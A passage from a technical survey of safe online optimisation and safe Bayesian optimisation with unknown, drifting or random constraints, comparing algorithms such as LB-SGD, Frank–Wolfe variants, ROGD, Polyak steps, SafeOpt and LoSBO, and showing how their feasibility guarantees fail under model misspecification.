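These orders of growth omit constants and logarithms. For a convex problem, halving ε takes 64 times as many readings. For a nonconvex problem, LB-SGD finds only an approximate stationary point, where the gradients of the nearly binding constraints almost balance the gradient of the loss. This point may be far from the best feasible action.

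Most of the readings are needed for accuracy rather than safety. To reach accuracy ε, the learner sets η to about ε and ends up at a slack of about η. There, an error of e in the slack changes the weight η/slack by about e/η. The convergence proof needs the error in ∇B to be at most about η, so e can be at most about η², which takes on the order of 1/η⁴ readings per step. Safety only requires e to be small compared with the slack, which takes on the order of 1/η² readings. With a noise scale of 0.1, reducing the error to η² takes 100 readings per step at η = 0.1 and a million at η = 0.01.

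The constants can be even worse. The proof guarantees that the slack stays above cη, where

c = ½ (ℓ / (4G(2m + 1)))^m.

Here G bounds the constraint gradients, and ℓ measures how directly the learner can move away from all nearby limits at once. Since ℓ cannot exceed G, c is at most 1/24 for one constraint, 1/800 for two and 3 × 10⁻⁹ for five. The number of readings per step grows as 1/c⁴, so the explicit bound is of no practical use with more than a few constraints.

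Usmanova and colleagues attribute the extra factor of 1/ε³, relative to a method for known constraints, to the safety requirement. But they know of no lower bound for safe convex optimisation with unknown constraints, so the factor is only a difference between two algorithms, and a better algorithm might eliminate it.

### Experiments with simulated robots

On small test problems, LB-SGD ran much faster than methods based on Gaussian processes, which fit a statistical model to the whole constraint function. In 20 dimensions it took 2.7 seconds, while LineBO, a Gaussian-process method designed for high dimensions, took about 17 minutes.

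The largest experiment uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The learned control policy has about 588,400 parameters. To obtain a safe starting policy, Usmanova and colleagues first trained each robot on an easier version of the task with a larger goal area. They then switched to the harder version and compared LB-SGD with an augmented Lagrangian method, which penalises violations with a weight that it adjusts during training. For all three robots, LB-SGD stayed within the constraint after the switch, while the other method's violations rose rapidly. LB-SGD's final policies were slightly worse at reaching the goal.

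These results don't test the theorem. The survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) points out that LB-SGD's guarantee depends on assumptions about the readings as well as on the barrier, the safe start and the step rule. In the robot experiment, the readings came from a learned model of the environment, and Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that such readings can be biased and need not be sub-Gaussian. The constraint limits only a policy's expected total cost, so a single run of a "safe" policy can still hit obstacles more often than the limit allows.

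### What linear constraints save

LB-SGD uses each step's readings only in that step. If the constraints are linear, all readings can contribute to a single estimate, so the learner needs far fewer. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* does this with a safe version of the Frank–Wolfe method. In step t, the learner measures the constraints at 2d points around its current action and updates its least-squares estimate of A and b. It then finds the corner ŝ of the estimated safe set that is best for the current gradient and moves a fraction 1/(t + 2) of the way towards it.

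The corner ŝ may be unsafe, but the learner moves only part of the way toward it. If the estimated boundary stayed fixed, each step would use up at most a fraction 1/(t + 2) of the remaining slack. The slack then shrinks like 1/t, which leads to the growing number of readings calculated in the section on feedback.

The safety theorem covers the actions x_t but not the measurement points around them, which may lie slightly outside the limit. For per-round feasibility, the designer has to tighten each constraint by the measurement distance times a bound on the length of the corresponding row of A.

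Safe Frank–Wolfe needs about d³/ε² constraint readings when the loss is convex and the learner sees its exact gradient. Fereydounian and colleagues extend the approach to nonconvex losses with Reliable Frank–Wolfe, which needs about d²/ε⁴ readings when the gradients are noisy. For d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 12,500 readings for safe Frank–Wolfe, 250,000 for Reliable Frank–Wolfe and 25 million for LB-SGD on a convex problem. The comparison leaves out constants and isn't entirely fair, since the three methods receive different information about the loss. Still, a designer who can justify a linear model should use it.

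The 2019 paper also compares safe Frank–Wolfe with a method that estimates the constraints once, near the starting action, and then optimises. In a run with 5,500 readings per method, safe Frank–Wolfe estimated the constraints better and reached a lower loss, because it took its readings along the path to the optimum. In practice, the learner can keep measuring until it has certified its next action. This took far fewer readings than the number in the theorem.

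### From convergence to regret

The guarantees for LB-SGD and the Frank–Wolfe methods cover the quality of the final action under a fixed loss, but not the losses incurred along the way. For a fixed convex loss, running LB-SGD for N readings and then repeating its final action gives a regret bound. The search adds at most order N to the regret, and the remaining rounds add about T/N^{1/6}. The bound is smallest when N is of order T^{6/7}, which makes the regret bound of order T^{6/7} too. Ignoring constants, that is about 139,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

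No such conversion works when an adversary changes the losses, because the convergence proofs follow the value of one fixed function B from step to step. The safety proof holds for any direction of movement, so the learner would still stay feasible, but it would have no regret bound.

Hutchinson and Alizadeh bound regret under changing losses in a setting with exact values, gradients and curvature bounds M and L. Their algorithm, Restrained Online Gradient Descent (ROGD), runs gradient descent on the optimistic set to get a target, then moves from the current action x_t towards that target as far as the pessimistic set allows.

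It can always go at least a fraction M/L of the way. To see this, let y be the full move to the target. Because the target is in the optimistic set,

g(x_t) + ∇g(x_t)·y + (M/2)‖y‖² ≤ 0.

For the shorter move μy with μ = M/L, the upper bound on the constraint value is

g(x_t) + μ∇g(x_t)·y + μ²(L/2)‖y‖² = g(x_t) + μ(∇g(x_t)·y + (M/2)‖y‖²).

The term in brackets is at most −g(x_t), so the whole expression is at most (1 − μ)g(x_t), which is not positive. The played action therefore stays close to the target. If gradients have length at most G and the action set has diameter D, regret is at most κDG√T, where κ = L/M. Gradient descent with a known constraint has the same bound without the factor κ.

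This bound does not depend on the starting slack, but M must be positive. A designer who knows only that the constraint is convex has to set M = 0, which makes κ infinite.

When the learner sees exact values at d + 1 points instead of gradients, Hutchinson and Alizadeh obtain regret of at most

2DG√(d(d/4 + κ − 1)T) + 1.

In ten dimensions with κ = 4, this is about 3.7 times the bound with gradients. After each move, the learner shrinks its action slightly towards the starting action to make room for the extra points.

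### Polyak feasibility steps

Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, remove the need for a lower bound on curvature. Their method works for any fixed convex constraint for which the learner observes the exact value and a subgradient v_t (the gradient, if the constraint is smooth). After an ordinary gradient step on the loss, the learner projects onto the half-space

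g(x_t) + v_t·(x − x_t) + ρ ≤ 0,

where ρ is a small safety margin. A simple formula gives this projection.

The half-space contains every action with slack of at least ρ, but it also contains unsafe ones, so projecting onto it does not guarantee safety by itself. The projection reduces the learner's distance from the set of actions with slack of at least ρ by at least a fixed fraction ξ, and the gradient step increases that distance by at most the step size times G. If the step size is small enough, the distance stays too small to use up the margin, so every action is safe.

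*Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses a margin of s/√T and a step size of ξs/(G·G_g·√T) when the learner knows a starting action with slack s, where G_g bounds the constraint's subgradients. Every action is then feasible with certainty, and regret is of order √T. Without a known safe action, the method's actions are feasible only after an initial period whose length grows as log T.

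The safe step size can be very small. In the curved example, with actions between −1 and 1 and a million rounds, a good choice of constants gives a step size of about 0.00001. The learner takes about 47,000 rounds to get from 0 to the limit, and its regret is about 12,000. ROGD, which also uses the curvature bounds, reaches the limit in 250 rounds with a regret of about 63. The Polyak margin in this example is only 0.00025, so the guarantee would not hold if the readings had noise of scale 0.1.

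Zhang also tightens the regret bound by using the actual sizes of the loss gradients instead of their maximum, and by subtracting a term for how far the projections move the learner. This lowered the bound by 38–43% in simulations. The simulations used ρ = 0, where the theory allows small violations, so they do not test per-round feasibility.

The regret of an adaptive version depends on the observed gradients, which helps when most are small. However, guaranteeing feasibility in every round requires a setting that makes the regret bound proportional to G√T again.

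| Method | Constraint | Constraint feedback | Losses | Guarantee besides feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Frank–Wolfe | Linear | Noisy values | Fixed, convex | Accuracy ε after about d³/ε² readings |
| Reliable Frank–Wolfe | Linear | Noisy values | Fixed, may be nonconvex | Accuracy ε after about d²/ε⁴ readings |
| LB-SGD | Curvature bounded above | Noisy values, with or without gradients | Fixed, may be nonconvex | Accuracy ε after about d²/ε⁶ readings (convex) or d²/ε⁷ (stationary point), from values only |
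| ROGD | Curvature bounded above and below | Exact value and gradient | Changing, convex | Regret of order κ√T |
| Multi-point ROGD | Curvature bounded above and below | Exact values at d + 1 points | Changing, convex and smooth | Regret of order d√T for fixed κ |
| Polyak steps | Convex | Exact value and subgradient | Changing, convex | Regret of order √T |

None of these methods handles noisy readings, a nonlinear constraint and changing losses at once. Sridharan and Yoo's general algorithm covers some such problems, but only in principle.

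## Constraints that change over time

The methods described so far use past readings to decide which actions are safe now, so they work only if the constraint stays the same. In practice, constraints can change as equipment wears out, demand varies, or a patient's tolerance for a drug shifts during treatment. A learner can still guarantee feasibility in every round, but only if there is a limit on how the constraint can change.

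### When nothing limits the change

Suppose a learner sends fluid through a left or a right pipe in each round. An adversary flips a coin each round to decide which pipe to block, and using a blocked pipe is unsafe. One of the two actions is always feasible, and the learner finds out after each round which pipe was blocked. Each choice is still unsafe with probability 1/2, so the chance of ten safe rounds in a row is 1 in 1,024.

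A third action, shutting off the flow, would be safe whatever the adversary does. It would make a guarantee possible, but the learner would have to choose it almost every time. Even if the left pipe has been open in every round so far, the adversary may block it in the next one, so the learner can use it with probability at most δ in any round. If the left pipe stays open throughout and flow is worth 1 per round, the learner's expected regret is at least (1 − δ)T.

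Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, call advance safety guarantees under arbitrary changes "an ill-posed problem". The amount of slack available is also unknowable. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) points out that when an adversary picks the constraints, finding this slack would require information about future rounds. (Even keeping the total violation sublinear is incompatible with sublinear regret against some benchmarks, as Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009.)

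The difficulty disappears if the learner sees the new constraint before it acts. The Safe-OGD algorithm in *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2023) obtains the current safe set before each action and projects onto it.

### How much margin a slow drift needs

If the constraint can change only slightly per round, old readings remain useful for a while. Suppose the learner repeats one action whose constraint value moves by at most 10⁻⁵ per round. Each reading has noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the learner uses three standard errors as its margin for noise. If it averages the last w readings, the oldest may be out of date by 10⁻⁵·w, so a sufficient total margin is

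0.3/√w + 10⁻⁵·w.

A longer window reduces the first term but increases the second. Their sum reaches its minimum of about 0.018 at w ≈ 610. For a fixed constraint, the margin would fall to 0.003 after 10,000 readings and 0.0003 after a million. For the changing constraint, it stays at 0.018 however long the run lasts. If each unit of slack reduces reward by one unit, the learner loses about 18,000 units of reward over a million rounds, and its regret grows linearly.

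| Largest change per round | Best window (rounds) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 28 | 0.085 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 130 | 0.039 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 610 | 0.018 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,800 | 0.0085 |

The margin grows as the cube root of the drift, so halving it requires a drift eight times slower.

Two adjustments partly offset each other. The readings in a window are on average half as old as the oldest one, so the learner can halve the second term, which lowers the best margin to 0.0145. But a joint guarantee over a million rounds requires 5.3 standard errors instead of three. Without the halving, this gives a window of about 890 rounds and a margin of 0.027.

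A learner that ignores the drift and averages all its readings is more likely to violate the constraint. If the constraint value rises by 10⁻⁵ in every round, the average lags 0.05 behind the true value after 10,000 rounds, but the safety margin the learner calculates is only 0.003. The drift is hard to detect because the noise in a single reading is 10,000 times the change per round. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) concludes from experiments that slow changes can make methods that assume a fixed environment more likely to deploy unsafe policies.

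### Slow drift with exact feedback

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, give an algorithm for constraints g_t(x) ≤ 0, where g_t(x) changes by at most a known amount v per round at every action x. After acting, the learner sees the entire loss function f_t and constraint function g_t, without noise. The learner needs a safe action for round 1, and some action must have slack of at least G in every round.

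In the simplest version, the learner picks the action x_t that minimises the previous loss f_{t−1} subject to

g_{t−1}(x) + v ≤ 0.

This action is safe because g_t(x_t) is at most g_{t−1}(x_t) + v. The guarantee holds with certainty, as there is no noise.

Solving a constrained problem in every round can be expensive. Hamoud and colleagues therefore use a primal-dual method, which replaces the constraint with a price λ ≥ 0 on the constraint value. Before round t, the learner:

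1. minimises f_{t−1}(x) + λ_{t−1}·g_{t−1}(x) over the known action set, and computes h = g_{t−1}(x) + v at the result;
2. sets the new price to λ_t = max(0, λ_{t−1} + γh);
3. minimises f_{t−1}(x) + λ_t·g_{t−1}(x), and plays the result.

Raising the price lowers the constraint value. If h is zero or negative, the learner can lower the price, but only by a limited amount. The constraint value changes by at most L_g²/μ per unit of price, where L_g is the largest slope of the constraint and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the losses, so a learning rate of γ = μ/L_g² is safe. If h is positive, the learner has to raise the price enough in a single step to restore the full margin v. This requires a rate of at least 2/μ_d, where μ_d is a lower bound on how strongly the constraint value responds to the price. This rate is always larger than μ/L_g², so the algorithm needs both.

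For example, suppose the loss is (x − 1)²/2 for x between 0 and 1, and the constraint is x ≤ b_t, where the limit b_t starts at 0.6 and falls by v = 0.001 per round until it reaches 0.5. The formulas then give learning rates of 1 and 32. When the learner is at the limit, h is 0.001, so the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.032 and the action drops by the same amount, although a drop of 0.001 would have been enough. In the next round the rate is 1, and the learner returns to the limit. It keeps alternating between the limit and a point 0.031 below it, whereas the simple version would stay at the limit.

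For both versions, dynamic regret (against the best feasible action in each round) is of order

√((V_f + V_g)T),

where V_f is the total change in the losses and V_g = vT is the most the constraint can change in total. If the losses are fixed, this is √v·T, which is linear in T for a constant v. The bound is sublinear only if v shrinks as the run gets longer. For instance, v = 1/T gives √T and v = 1/√T gives T^{3/4}. If the losses are convex but may have no curvature, the bounds become (V_f + V_g)^{1/3}·T^{2/3} for the simple version and (V_f + V_g)^{1/7}·T^{6/7} for the primal-dual one.

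An inequality in their proof implies a better bound for the simple version. After the first round, its regret is at most 2V_f + 2pV_g, where p bounds how much one unit of slack can reduce the loss. This result does not require curved losses. With fixed losses, v = 10⁻⁵ and p = 1, the bound is 20 over a million rounds, while √v·T is about 3,200.

Regret proportional to V_g is unavoidable in general. Suppose the loss is −x and the limit in each round is either 0.5 or 0.5 + v, depending on a coin flip. A learner that must be safe with certainty can never go above 0.5, so its expected regret is at least vT/2. For v = 10⁻⁵, this bound is 5 over a million rounds, whereas the learner with noisy readings lost 18,000. Almost all of that loss comes from noise, because the drift prevents the learner from averaging over enough rounds to remove it.

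Other methods for drifting constraints allow violations. In *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (2023), the change in the constraints per round shrinks like 1/t, but the bound permits a violation of order 1/√t in round t. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on total violation that includes a term proportional to T times the drift per round, so a constant drift can lead to a constant average violation rather than a constant loss of reward.

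### Random constraints

If each round's constraint is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, old readings stay valid. With enough readings, the learner can estimate the average constraint to any precision, but it cannot predict the next draw.

Hutchinson and colleagues extend OSOCO, their scaling method for fixed constraints, to random linear constraints A_t x ≤ b_t. After each round, the learner sees the whole loss function but only the value of A_t x_t − b_t, where x_t is the action it played. The algorithm treats the random variation around the average constraint as measurement noise. It needs bounds on the size of A_t and b_t, and a starting action that satisfies the average constraint with known positive slack.

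Expected regret against the best action for the average constraint is of order d√T, or d^{3/2}√T for the efficient version. The safety guarantee, however, is only that

E[A_t x_t − b_t] ≤ 0 in every round.

This is much weaker than per-round feasibility. Suppose the limit in the small example is still 0.5, but the toxicity per unit of dose is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. A dose of 0.5 satisfies the constraint on average, but in half the rounds its toxicity is 0.75, which breaks the limit. Only doses up to 1/3 are safe in both cases. More data about the average would not help, because the learner needs to know the worst value that can occur.

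In Hutchinson and colleagues' simulations with random constraints, OSOCO had no violation on average over 30 trials. *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2023) also achieves zero violation in expectation, with √T expected regret, using a variant of drift-plus-penalty.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee for the expected cost. It studies Markov decision processes, where each round is an episode of several steps and each action affects the situation at the next step. The learner follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in every situation. If the learner starts with a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, then with high probability the expected cost of its policy stays within the limit in every episode.

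S-OPS mixes this baseline with a more promising policy. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the baseline has an expected cost of 0.3, and the other policy might have an expected cost of 0.9. S-OPS then runs the baseline with probability 2/3, because 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5. In a third of such episodes, it therefore runs a policy whose expected cost may be well above the limit.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that S-OPS has regret of order √T/s, where s is the starting slack. Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, begins by safely searching for a policy with more slack, and then uses that policy as its baseline. Let s_max be the largest slack that any policy has. The search takes on the order of 1/(s·s_max) episodes to find a policy with at least half of s_max, and total regret is of order

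√T/s_max + 1/(s·s_max).

A lower bound of the same order shows that this dependence on T and the two slacks is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With a starting slack of 0.05, a largest slack of 0.5 and a million episodes, the formula gives about 2,040, compared with 20,000 for √T/s (ignoring constants). A poor baseline therefore slows learning at the start, but not necessarily throughout the run.

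### Gaussian-process methods for changing systems

Gaussian-process methods, which predict a function's value from readings at similar actions, can handle nonlinear constraints that change over time. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes two ways to deal with stale data. The first builds time into the model, so that old readings count for less. The second deletes old readings, either by keeping only a sliding window of recent ones or by starting again after a change.

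*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, chooses from a finite set of actions and needs known bounds on how much the constraint value can change between rounds and between neighbouring actions. To certify an action, it takes a lower confidence bound on the slack at an action that was safe in the previous round and subtracts the most the slack could fall over one round and over the distance between the two actions. If the lower bound is 0.1 and the slack can change by at most 1 per unit of distance and fall by at most 0.02 per round, TVSafeOpt can certify actions up to 0.08 away.

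With probability at least 1 − δ, TVSafeOpt certifies only feasible actions in every round. The guarantee also assumes sub-Gaussian noise and a correct bound on the complexity of the functions. The safe set can shrink, unlike most safe sets for fixed constraints, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty. A designer therefore needs a safe way to shut the system down, which is again an action that is safe under every constraint. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal action only if the reward and constraints stop changing for long enough.

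In a simulation where the safe region moved back and forth, the starting action became unsafe for part of each cycle. SafeOpt, a standard method for fixed constraints, kept this action in its safe set, while TVSafeOpt removed it. In a second test, with three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe actions than SafeOpt's, but its regret was 74.9% higher. Some unsafe actions remained, so the theorem's guarantee did not fully carry over to this test. Li and colleagues note that the bounds on change are hard to estimate in practice. They also describe a version that does not use these bounds, but the safety theorem does not cover it.

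Holzapfel and colleagues consider abrupt but infrequent changes. Their algorithm, ETSO, compares each reading with the model's prediction. If the difference is too large, it deletes its data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. ETSO needs a backup that is safe in every condition the system can enter and a minimum time between changes, and it must detect every change that matters.

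ETSO cannot respond to a change until it has taken a reading under the new conditions. Holzapfel and colleagues assume that the current controller will not cause a system failure in the round when the change happens, but its performance may fall below the normal safety threshold. Their guarantee is weaker than per-round feasibility in that round. In their quadcopter experiments, ETSO remained safe after changes that caused SafeOpt to fail.

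When a change has a cause that the learner can measure, such as the outside temperature for a heating controller, the learner can include the measurement in its model and calculate the safe set for current conditions before acting. Li and colleagues point out that existing guarantees for this approach assume an initial safe set for each condition, and that finding the best action requires every condition to recur often. Time never repeats, so the learner cannot simply treat the date as another measured condition.

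There is still little evidence from physical systems. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* covers 110 papers with hardware experiments. Only two of the 110 address problems that change over time, and both are among the 16 that involve safe exploration.

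## How the guarantee fails when the model is wrong

The failure probability δ accounts only for unlucky noise, not for misspecification, where the true constraint or noise lies outside the class the algorithm assumes. Under misspecification, an algorithm with δ = 0.01 can violate the constraint in almost every run.

### What 1 − δ is conditional on

The guarantees for linear constraints depend on five assumptions. The table shows how each could fail in the small example, where the limit is 0.5, the learner assumes that a ≤ 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

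| Assumption | Example of a failure | Consequence | Does it show in the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constraint is linear | Toxicity is x + 0.5x² | The learner overestimates the limit | Only if it compares different doses |
| The bound on a is correct | a = 3 | The first dose, 0.25, has a toxicity of 0.75 | Yes, but only after the violation |
| The noise scale is correct | The standard deviation is 0.3 | A margin of three standard errors is really one | Yes, in the spread of repeated readings, unless large errors are rare |
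| The starting action is safe | The usual dose is 0.6 and a = 1 | Violations from round 1 | Yes, in the average of repeated readings |
| The sensor measures the right quantity | It reads 10% low and a = 1 | The learner settles near 0.556 | No |

The sensor error is the hardest to find because a sensor that reads 10% low when a = 1 produces the same data as a perfect sensor when a = 0.9. More readings only make the learner more confident in the wrong limit. Safe Bayesian optimization has a related problem when part of the constraint is an estimate. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) studies this case, in which the learner never observes the true constraint value.

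The method of Amani and colleagues, which infers the constraint from the losses, similarly cannot detect an error in the designer's choice of the matrix B. The losses fit the model perfectly even when B is wrong, and the learner has no direct measurements of the constraint to check against.

### A constraint that curves

Suppose toxicity at dose x is x + 0.5x², so it reaches the limit of 0.5 at x = 0.414. An explore-first learner like the one in the SO-PGD example takes all its early readings at x = 0.25. They average 0.281, or 1.125 per unit of dose. A straight line can match the average at a single dose exactly, so these readings give no sign that the linear model is wrong. The learner estimates the maximum safe dose as 0.5/1.125 = 0.444, where the true toxicity is 0.543.

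More exploration makes this learner less safe. At the real limit, toxicity per unit of dose is 1.207, which is 0.082 above the estimate. A margin of three standard errors covers this gap only if the learner takes fewer than about 210 exploratory readings. With 11,300 readings, the number that would be best if the model were correct, the margin shrinks to 0.011. The learner then chooses a dose of 0.440, which has a toxicity of 0.537, and repeats it in all 988,700 remaining rounds.

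A learner that keeps updating its estimate corrects the error. The estimate is an average of toxicity per unit over all past doses, with more weight on higher doses. As the learner gives more doses near 0.44, the estimate rises and the next dose falls. The dose settles at the real limit, where x(1 + 0.5x) = 0.5.

| Learner, with a margin of three standard errors | Unsafe rounds in a million | Total excess over the limit |
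|---|---|---|
| Explores for 11,300 rounds, then fixes its limit | 988,700 | 36,000 |
| Explores for 11,300 rounds, then keeps updating | About 110,000 | About 260 |
| Updates from the start and always plays its current safe limit | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that every estimate equals its expected value. With random noise, the third learner is also less safe than it appears. Its early, lower doses pull the estimate down, which uses up about a quarter of its margin, so a margin of 5.3 standard errors protects it only as well as one of 3.9. The chance that the noise exceeds the margin in a given round rises from about 6 in 100 million to about 4 in 100,000. A union bound over a million rounds then exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

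Self-correction also requires constraint readings throughout the run. An operator who removes the sensors after the exploration phase, as SO-PGD allows, would never find out about the violations.

### Widening the margin for a known model error

If the designer knows that the constraint differs from some linear function by at most ε at every action, the learner can allow for this. Model error affects the calculation twice, because it biases the readings behind the estimate and also changes the constraint value at the new action. After t readings, a sufficient condition for safety is

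â_t·x + (β_t + ε√t)‖x‖_V⁻¹ + ε ≤ b.

The √t term comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum of the errors. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes a similar widening for LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm for linear bandits.

In the example, the line 1.207x stays within 0.0214 of the true curve for doses up to 0.5. With ε = 0.0214 and many readings at 0.25, the condition permits doses up to 0.395, where toxicity is 0.473. The learner is now safe, but its dose stays at least 0.019 below the real limit however long it explores. Over a million rounds, this adds about 19,000 to its regret.

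Regret proportional to εT is typical of misspecified problems. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) widens the confidence bounds of a nonlinear model in a similar way, and shows that no algorithm can avoid the εT term in general. If only a few actions deviate from the linear model, a learner may not detect them. Ghosh (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, shows that any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear problems must have linear regret on some problems of this kind. Both results concern rewards, but when the same error affects a constraint, the learner may also violate it.

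A bound on curvature can give a more useful margin than ε. If toxicity is zero at zero dose and its second derivative is at most M, then exact knowledge of toxicity at 0.25 limits toxicity at any higher dose x to

1.125x + (M/2)·x(x − 0.25).

With M = 1, the correct value here, this expression equals x + 0.5x² and gives exactly the real limit. With M = 2 it gives 0.394, so doubling the bound lowers the limit by only 0.02. But the designer has to know M in advance, because readings at 0.25 contain no information about it.

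### SafeOpt and its norm bound

A designer who doubts that the constraint is linear can instead use a Gaussian process, which predicts a value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every action x. Its kernel is a function that specifies how much a measurement at one action reduces uncertainty about the constraint at another. The kernel's length scale sets how quickly this effect declines with the distance between the actions.

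Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt for problems where a function must stay above a threshold h. SafeOpt calculates a lower confidence bound

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β_t σ(x).

SafeOpt enlarges a known safe set by the same rule as TVSafeOpt, but without the allowance for change over time. It adds an action x′ if some action x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance and L bounds the function's slope. It then measures the most uncertain action among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

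StageOpt, by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, first enlarges the safe set and then optimises within it. It can therefore measure safety and performance separately, for example by asking a patient only about comfort in the first stage. Every action is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, given a safe starting set, sub-Gaussian noise, a correct L, and

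β_t = B + R√( 2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ)) ).

R is the noise scale, and γ_{t−1} is the most information that t − 1 readings could provide. B is a bound on the function's norm, which measures how large and how variable the function is relative to the kernel. (The theorem actually bounds the squared norm by B. This is a slip that matters when B is below 1, because the norm can then exceed the B in β_t.)

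If the kernel equals 1 at distance zero, the norm is at least the function's highest absolute value, but it can be much larger. A function whose absolute value never exceeds 1 can have a norm of 10 if it changes quickly over short distances. Readings can therefore show that the norm bound B is too small, but not that it is large enough.

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on spinal cord stimulation with one tetraplegic patient. In 564 trials over 10 weeks, it chose no unsafe stimulation patterns and eventually outperformed the physicians' best choice. This is encouraging but does not show that the norm bound was correct. Even if the trials had been independent, 564 safe trials would be compatible with a violation rate of about 0.5% per trial.

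### Violations with a wrong norm bound

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of replaced β_t with a heuristic, often a constant such as 2 or 3. To test the consequences, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with δ set to 0.01.

| Algorithm | Runs that never began exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
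|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Performance measures how far above the threshold the final action is, where 100% is the best possible. The average violation rate can greatly understate the risk to a designer, whose one system may be like the worst function. With B = 2.5, only 0.86% of all runs were unsafe, which is less than δ. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst one the violation rate was 13 times δ.

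Choosing a very large B isn't a good solution either. When B was twice the correct value, the algorithm was safe, but in two thirds of the runs it did not begin exploring. Fiedler and colleagues also found violations when the kernel's length scale was four times too long, even though they gave SafeOpt the norm of the true function.

Some algorithms adapt to an unknown length scale, but their guarantees usually concern regret. According to *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026), one method gradually adjusts the length scale on a schedule that does not depend on the data, which leads to too much exploration. Fiedler and colleagues point out that such methods may also try unsafe actions. Another approach constructs confidence bounds that remain valid when the prior is wrong. In the simulations of *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian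 processes* (2020), these bounds helped the learner find the optimum when the prior was wrong but slowed it down when the prior was right.

### Safety from a slope bound

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe action would be most useful. To decide which actions are safe, it needs a bound L on the slope of the function and a bound E on the size of the noise. For an upper limit of 0.5, a reading y at dose x makes a new dose x′ safe if

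y + E + L|x′ − x| ≤ 0.5.

The true value at x is at most y + E, and it can rise by at most L|x′ − x| between x and x′. If both bounds are correct, every action is safe with certainty, whatever the kernel or norm.

In the curved example with noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope is at most 2 for doses up to 1, so the designer can set L = 2 and E = 0.1. A reading at 0.25 with noise close to −0.1 then shows that doses up to 0.359 are safe. After enough such readings, the learner gets close to the real limit. With E = 0.2, it can't go beyond a dose of 0.342, because it always has to allow for another 0.1 of toxicity.

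A wrong slope bound is as dangerous as a wrong norm bound. With L = 1, the same reading at 0.25 would permit a dose of 0.469, where toxicity is 0.579. Normally distributed noise is also unbounded, so the designer must choose an E that the noise is unlikely to exceed during the run, and the guarantee is no longer certain.

L and E have the advantage that an engineer can interpret them. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that engineers currently have no reliable way to obtain a norm bound. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that finding L is not trivial either, but reports that researchers have used the method to tune a car's steering controller.

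### Estimating the norm, and doing without it

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the readings and sets B to a high value from the range of those functions' norms. In a test with 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. With the settings from their experiments, their theorem gives a probability of about 89% that the whole run is safe.

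This result depends on the true function's norm coming from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the unknown function. If the real system is more irregular than the random functions, the estimate can be too low. Their method requires guessing a distribution instead of a single number. This guess can use the data, but it is no easier to verify.

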